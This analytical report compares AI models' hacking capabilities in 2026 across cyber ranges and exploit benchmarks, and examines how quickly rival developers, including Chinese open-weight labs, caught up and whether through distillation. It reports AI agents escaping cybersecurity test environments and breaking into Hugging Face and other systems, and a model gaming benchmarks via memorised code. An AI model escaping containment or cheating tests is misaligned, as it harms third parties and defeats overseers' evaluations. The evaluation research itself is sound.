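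Differences between companies look larger. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete multi-step attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none. But the three models also differed in general capability, and on long tasks a modestly weaker model can fail every run. A fair test would compare models with the same general score, or have one developer train two copies of a model, one with security exercises and one without.

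Until someone publishes such a test, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 gives a rough idea of how much emphasis in training could matter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in cyber scores and Mythos Preview about seven. If Anthropic's training choices accounted for the whole difference, they would have put Mythos Preview roughly four months further ahead, although the ranges around the two estimates overlap. The trend itself may also partly reflect emphasis, since OpenAI was by then training its models to find flaws too.

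## Which developers have reached the same cyber capability, and how quickly?

OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, though it stayed far behind on others. Chinese developers of open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. There is much less evidence about Google, Meta and xAI. All of these comparisons depend on the choice of test, and the tests differ a lot.

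### What the tests measure

AISI's narrow tasks are short exercises in particular skills, such as cryptography or attacking websites. The model has to exploit a weakness in a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them, from a general technical background to more than ten years in security. Its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks, only eight of them at the expert level. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

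"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that imitates a company's network, with about 20 computers in four connected sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI reports how many attempts completed all 32 steps and the average number of steps completed. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

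ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests only the writing of exploits. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. According to Cheng and colleagues, the test divides this work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each capability automatically. At the top tier, an attacker could run any code. Some evaluators report the share of capabilities a model reached, while others count the flaws on which it reached the top tier. The two figures can differ widely because a model can reach many lower capabilities without ever reaching the top tier.

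ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 known flaws in V8, the core of the Linux operating system and various other programs. In the standard version, the model has two hours per flaw and the usual security protections are off. The benchmark's authors told Epoch AI that about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Epoch AI treats 584 as the maximum score. Mythos Preview exploited 157, which is 17 per cent of all the flaws but 27 per cent of the 584 that a perfect model could probably exploit.

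### Anthropic and OpenAI

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck on ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones.

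OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, released only seven weeks earlier, averaged 52.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, so the two companies looked about level at this point.

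AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per model, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs. The completion rates on The Last Ones therefore don't prove that Mythos Preview was ahead, though its Cooling Tower result and higher average number of steps are some further evidence that it was.

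ExploitBench showed a much clearer gap between the two companies. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of six attempts at each. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws, only with special surrounding software. Anthropic ran its own models, and Cheng and colleagues then checked the results and transcripts.

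The gap looks smaller if lower capabilities count too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 per cent of the available capabilities on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 evidently achieved some of the lower capabilities but failed at the most advanced ones. On CAISI's own set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 70.5 per cent to 65.6, but the difference could be due to chance.

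According to Epoch AI's review, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had a lead at all because some were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and others were relying on tests where both models already scored near the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later and were hard enough to show the difference. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, to estimate how far each model was ahead of trend.

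No public test was hard enough to compare the best models at finding software flaws, so Epoch AI looked at flaws recorded in real software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

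Rivals probably had much of the skill for finding flaws before Anthropic's announcement. Matching Anthropic in writing exploits seems to have taken them longer than the two weeks between the announcement and GPT-5.5.

By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable models also reached the top tier of ExploitBench on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. The assessment doesn't name these models. Anthropic had released a stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, so the ExploitBench average could depend heavily on Anthropic's models and doesn't establish that a second company had caught up at writing exploits.

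### Google, Meta and xAI

The clearest early results for Google and Meta come from CyScenarioBench, which tests complete multi-step attacks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero, but the scores have different implications because the models came out almost five months apart.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Irregular, which built the CyScenarioBench test, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of that year. Google was therefore not behind other developers at the time. Closed models began to succeed on the test only in early 2026.

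Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, so its score of zero on long attacks suggests that Meta was behind. But Meta wasn't far behind in general capability, so the zero doesn't mean that it would have needed a long time to catch up. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Muse Spark scored 155.1, almost the same as February's Opus 4.6 (155.3) and three points below GPT-5.5. The likely ranges around these scores are several points wide.

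In a test from November 2026, the Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications it had built for the purpose, then ran its own flaw-hunting software on them with different models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 per cent of the flaws per run. It ranked third of seven, behind open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and ahead of the models from xAI and OpenAI.

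This isn't good evidence that xAI was weak, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also finished below Google's model. The result probably depended a good deal on how well each model suited A Security's software. It does show that by November several developers had models that could find most of the flaws in a small web application, a much easier task than attacking a whole network. It's still unclear how well xAI's models can carry out long attacks or write exploits, and when Google first matched Mythos Preview at either.

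### Open-weight models from China

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro fell short of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

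AISI couldn't tell whether the models got stuck on the range because they didn't know how to do the next step or because they lost track of a long job. It also considers the range results weaker evidence, since it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The joint British and American assessment found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no open-weight model in AISI's July comparison had done. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

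Kimi K3 was further behind on exploits. It reached ExploitBench's top tier on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on about 20. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its share of the capabilities was 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of a Claude model whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests.

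Irregular got similar results from its own tests. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model it had seen complete a CyScenarioBench challenge, a few months after closed models began to do so. The model failed to produce a verified result on a harder set that requires original research on real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap comes more from difficulty keeping a long operation on track than from a lack of security knowledge.

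A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios. Japan's AI safety institute later found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models they had been expecting since April "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found that both could build complete exploits by themselves. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is too small to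 mean much. Anthropic had some interest in this finding, because it supported its original warning and its criticism of a competitor that publishes its models' weights. But the finding is consistent with Z.ai's own reported result of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which is close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two organisations may have run the test differently.

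By then Anthropic's newer model was ahead again. Z.ai's comparison gave Mythos 5 a score of 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench, eWeek reported.

GLM-5.3 was also less impressive on long attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result yet for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The closed models clearly did better, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the sets of scenarios were different.

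In November the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. In the harder one, the model had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's most capable cyber model, which only approved partners can use, achieved 81 per cent of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED. On the harder network, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

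The overall percentages are averages over the two networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If each network counted equally, DeepSeek must have scored about 78 per cent on the easier one, compared with about 75 for OpenAI. OpenAI's overall lead would then come entirely from the longer and more complicated attack, much as Irregular's results would suggest.

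### How far behind the open-weight models are

To turn scores into a lag in months, evaluators usually combine each model's results on many tests into a single score. They then find when the best closed model had the score that the open-weight model has now. On CAISI's scale, for example, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model that scores 400 points higher would solve it about 91 per cent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

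The published estimates don't agree very closely.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, open-weight models in general | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
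| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |

The October estimate comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research. The American government's estimate for the same model, GLM-5.3, was only about four months. Both are estimates of hacking ability from pooled tests, so the difference gives some idea of how much the choice of tests and the pooling method can affect the result.

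Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight developers are further behind in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a February 2026 model in hacking but a December 2025 model, GPT-5.2, in overall ability. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI found it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. These mixed findings don't settle whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other skills.

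It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of the new range. A single release can also change the answer, because the lag looks longest just before an open-weight developer releases a model, when its best public model is most out of date.

Even a constant lag can hide a growing difference in what the models can do. AISI estimates how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it 80 per cent of the time. If that length doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

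2^(L/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the leading model could complete tasks 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind could. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which raised that ratio to 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Open-weight developers would have had to improve much faster than before just to stay six months behind.

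### Why one model can have several lags

Kimi K3 shows how much the lag can depend on the measure. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 finished it once, just over three months after Mythos Preview was announced. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older. Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview's top-tier exploits at all, so the length of the lag on that measure was not yet known.

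The measured lag also depends on whether a test is hard enough. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, the best models are probably already near the maximum score. Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for Mythos 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag at all. Once the leaders can't score any higher on a test, followers' scores can keep catching up even if the leaders have moved far ahead elsewhere.

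Results also depend on how evaluators count successes. Mythos Preview solved 21 of 41 flaws and succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or about 14 per cent. These results are roughly consistent, although they seem to show quite different levels of ability. At that rate per attempt, if every flaw were equally difficult, six attempts at each would produce at least one success on 59 per cent of them, or about 24 flaws. Counting a flaw as solved after any one success is sensible if an attacker can keep trying, while the rate per attempt is more useful if a failed attempt would alert the target.

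Some models do better on tests because their training data included the answers. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model made some use of the original code, which it had memorised in training. It could then find the flaw by comparing the two versions, without necessarily understanding it. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well, so it isn't clear that this gives open-weight models an advantage.

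Some evidence suggests that public tests overstate these models' abilities. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, Z.ai ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test written by CAISI. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version.

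The gap between developers can be shorter on other tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, beat Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on ten simulated break-ins that a security company had based on flaws it found itself. For an organisation concerned mainly with attacks of this sort, the gap would have been at most two months, rather than the four to seven that AISI's tests suggested.

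### Token limits and release dates

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens on narrow tasks makes old and new models comparable, but understates what the best ones can do. Without the limit, the leading models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tight limit probably makes the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is. But when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 of its tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

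An attacker is more likely to have a limited budget than a token limit. A full run at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. Repeated attempts would help only if the cheaper model had some chance of success each time. A model that finishes in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, would have a 65 per cent chance of finishing at least once in ten tries, provided the attempts were independent and the target's owner didn't notice the failures.

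Release dates are a rough guide to when a developer had a capability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag is about six months if measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, to late August, when Z.ai's two-week delay was due to end. Counting from the Mythos Preview announcement is better for judging how long the public had to prepare, while counting from 24 February is better for judging how quickly Z.ai caught up at building such models.

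Chinese companies also tend to release models much sooner after finishing them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* estimates that Z.ai takes days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and says the American companies very likely have far better models in-house. If so, comparing release dates makes Z.ai look closer to its American rivals than it is. Those unreleased models would not change the date on which a capability becomes freely available.

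### Attacks on real systems

AISI's ranges are easier targets than most well-run companies because nobody defends them, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers ensured that a route to the end exists. AISI concludes only that a model that finishes The Last Ones can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. A model could lead on the ranges and still be poor at avoiding detection, and no published estimate of the lag between developers accounts for this.

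Real software is a somewhat tougher test. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found the flaws, so GLM-5.3 didn't have to discover them, but ordinary users did not yet have the fixes.

The most direct evidence comes from an accidental breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its agents, models working by themselves with tools, had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

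Anthropic then found three intrusions in its own records. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that both companies had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

By the summer of 2026, agents from at least two developers had broken into systems that belonged to someone else. These break-ins are better evidence than the cyber range results that the ability works outside a simulation and that more than one company had it. They can't be used to measure the lag between developers, because there is no count of the real systems that agents from these or other companies tried and failed to enter.

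## How much of the catching up was independent?

A little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced a model that matched it on some tests. The timing doesn't show whether Z.ai did the research itself or copied someone else's. Evidence about that has to come from what developers publish about their training and from what rivals notice. There is more such evidence about two earlier advances, the language model GPT-3 and the reasoning model o1, than about hacking.

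### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Its design was familiar, but its size made it unexpectedly useful. OpenAI had also published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as it gets more parameters, data and computing power.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how other developers came to have models similar to GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. The first successful deliberate replication was Meta's OPT-175B, published after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed. Cottier required a replication to have the same architecture and to score within 2 per cent of the original, and OPT-175B only just qualified. When a reader later doubted that it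 should count, Cottier conceded that he had missed some important evidence.

Money was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for the final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta's equivalent figures were $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because newer chips were far more efficient. Experienced staff were the next biggest obstacle, while data cost comparatively little. Cottier thinks that knowing GPT-3's published training settings saved a replicator about 8 per cent of the computing cost, and that EleutherAI saved about a month by using them.

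Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and staff to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of sponsored computing and free software. SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023), a dated list from an American think tank, has no entries between GPT-3 and January 2021, then 25 for 2021. The list mixes models of very different kinds, but several were at least as large as GPT-3. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* mentions models with 178 to 204 billion parameters from Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

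Cottier also estimates that, if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. He concludes that independent discovery played little part in what actually happened, because other developers read OpenAI's papers first. Such estimates are rare, and this one is a single researcher's judgement, although he consulted about 30 experts. It suggests that publication sped up the later models, but that somebody would have built one fairly soon anyway.

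### OpenAI's o1 and two Chinese rivals

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but team members said they had used reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

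According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview model by November 2024 that performed about as well as o1-preview. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. Neither company could have copied the other's report, though both had seen o1.

DeepSeek also built an experimental version called R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe in detail. They started with V3-Base, a DeepSeek model trained to predict text, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. The training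 method then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can change at once.

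R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 rounds of training. Its answers also became much longer, and it started to check its work and try other approaches.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of solving a problem would get at least one of 16 independent attempts right 93 per cent of the time, but a model with a 0.1 per cent chance would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. The method therefore works only on a base model that is already fairly good. Guo and colleagues had tried it on two smaller models, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME.

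### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

V3-Base may have gained some of its ability from the output of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they trained it on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from other models. But they found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raises the possibility that such text helped make V3-Base so good at guessing.

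Others suspected deliberate copying. Fortune (2025) reported indications that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to start R1's reasoning training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check this because the company has not published the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which questions the paper's claims of innovation, calls for mandatory documentation of training data.

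DeepSeek's own results make the denial fairly credible, at least for mathematics. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 began its training with thousands of worked examples, which is where copied reasoning could most easily have entered. Yet R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, barely better than R1-Zero's 77.9. R1's lead was larger in coding contests, where its rating was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. Copied examples might explain some of that gap, but R1 also had a lot of other training. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest the method works well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

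Guo and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. It was released in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version. The paper does not make clear whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before o1 came out. If DeepSeek did, it was already working on the same idea when OpenAI announced its success, and R1 is much better evidence of independent rediscovery.

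o1 probably helped other developers catch up sooner. DeepSeek did not need OpenAI for its method of comparing answers within a group, which its researchers had published earlier in 2024. The training that turned V3-Base into R1 cost only about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Many companies could have afforded that training, but few had a strong reason to try it until o1 showed that it would work. Rivals also learned from OpenAI staff's statements which general method to try. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the report on Moonshot's model, cites OpenAI where it explains the decision to train reasoning by reinforcement.

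The two Chinese companies reached similar methods by somewhat different paths. Moonshot first trained its model on long worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that the first stage was not essential. Neither company ended up using tree search, which explores many possible continuations of an answer, although DeepSeek tried it.

Another possible explanation for the timing is that base models had only just become good enough for this kind of training. In that case, R1 might have appeared at about the same time without o1. V3-Base dates from December 2024. Both explanations could be partly right, and nobody outside DeepSeek has the dated records needed to tell them apart.

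Reasoning models that came after R1 are much weaker evidence of independence, because DeepSeek had published the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 up to September.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer that could rediscover a skill may still find it cheaper to copy. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on a base model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 per cent when trained instead on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning to distil R1 into models like this.

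In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks.

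Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses and other technical records, and that some of Moonshot's requests contained details matching the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

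These figures are better evidence that copying happened than of how much it helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1. Moonshot's total is more than four times the R1 number, and MiniMax's is about sixteen times. The comparison is rough because an exchange is not always a training example. In some of DeepSeek's requests, Claude graded answers. This would let another model learn by reinforcement from its own attempts, with Claude's grades as rewards, which is neither ordinary distillation nor independent work.

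Anthropic concludes that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in that conclusion, which it uses to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China. Only Anthropic can examine its full records.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They were right that it is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts and violations of terms of service. Fortune (2026) asked where standard practice begins.

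Whether the rival gave permission makes no difference to the question of rediscovery.

Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. R1-Zero supports the second view for reasoning, since DeepSeek evidently had a method that worked. There is less evidence for that view in the coding and tool use that Chinese models had learned by 2026. The distillers were after those skills, which are also a large part of hacking, so a company could copy much of what a hacker needs without asking Claude about hacking.

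### What Kimi K3's uneven scores suggest

In 2026 the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's test results seemed to fit the accusation, because it came close to the leading models on general tests but was far behind at writing exploits. Because of Anthropic's safeguards, a model trained on Claude's outputs would have seen plenty of good programming but very few exploits. British and American testers turned off these safeguards when they measured the American models, so they measured skills that would have been hard to copy by training on outputs produced with the safeguards on.

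But a model could easily be good at coding and weak at writing exploits without any copying. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic built without distilling a foreign rival, was strong at programming but almost never produced a working exploit. If exploit writing tends to appear later than general coding skill, any model a few months behind the leaders would look much like Kimi K3.

In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raises a different suspicion, that Moonshot may have tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. He also thinks that open-weight models can be worse than closed ones at applying their skills to unfamiliar work. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, were further behind on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. Developers can cause either problem without using outputs from anyone else's models.

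Anthropic released Fable in June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used it only late in training. Using it that late is possible, given how quickly MiniMax reportedly switched to a new model. But earlier versions of Claude are a more plausible source for most of whatever Moonshot copied.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released it a month after Kimi K3, and it wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's safeguards kept distillers from copying exploit writing, Z.ai must have developed much of the skill through its own training. If the safeguards failed, they are a poor explanation for Kimi K3's weakness. But the two companies may have had different access or put different effort into hacking, and Z.ai could have copied general coding skill and then developed the rest itself.

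Kimi K3's scores are therefore weak evidence of distillation, and Anthropic's account records are much stronger evidence. A better test would compare the model's results on tasks Claude refuses with its results on equally difficult tasks Claude answers. If Kimi K3 did badly only on the tasks Claude refuses, copying would be a more convincing explanation.

### Stolen weights and departing staff

None of these accusations involves stolen weights. Cottier's 2022 study left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part by then. A company that stole a model and published the weights would run a large risk of being caught, since the owner could compare them with the original. It would be safer to keep the stolen model private and train a new one on its outputs. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell that apart from ordinary distillation, so the lack of a known case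 is only moderately reassuring.

There is more evidence of people moving between companies, but little about what they took with them. Papernotes' *GPT-3* mentions that Dario and Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI and were involved in GPT-3 before they helped found Anthropic, so the two rivals shared a good deal of knowledge from the start. OpenAI has also published the names of the people who built o1, including its foundational contributors, which recruiters can use to find them. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describes constant attempts by rivals to hire the company's researchers.

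DeepSeek seems to have lost few of the people behind R1 in the months after its release. Guo and colleagues marked the authors who had left, and none were core contributors. But other companies could already learn how the method worked from the paper, so they had less need to hire the people behind it.

### The most independent matches

The cases differ in what the follower could have taken from the leader. In the table, each gap is the time from the leader's announcement or release to the follower's, except that Gopher's gap ends on the date DeepMind built the model.

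| Match | Gap | What the follower had from the leader | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, after GPT-3 | 7 months | Existence proof and published methods | Fairly low |
| OPT-175B, after GPT-3 | 23 months | Existence proof and detailed methods, which Meta set out to replicate | Low |
| DeepSeek-R1, after o1 | 4 months | Existence proof, a hint about the method and some OpenAI text from the web | Fairly high for the method |
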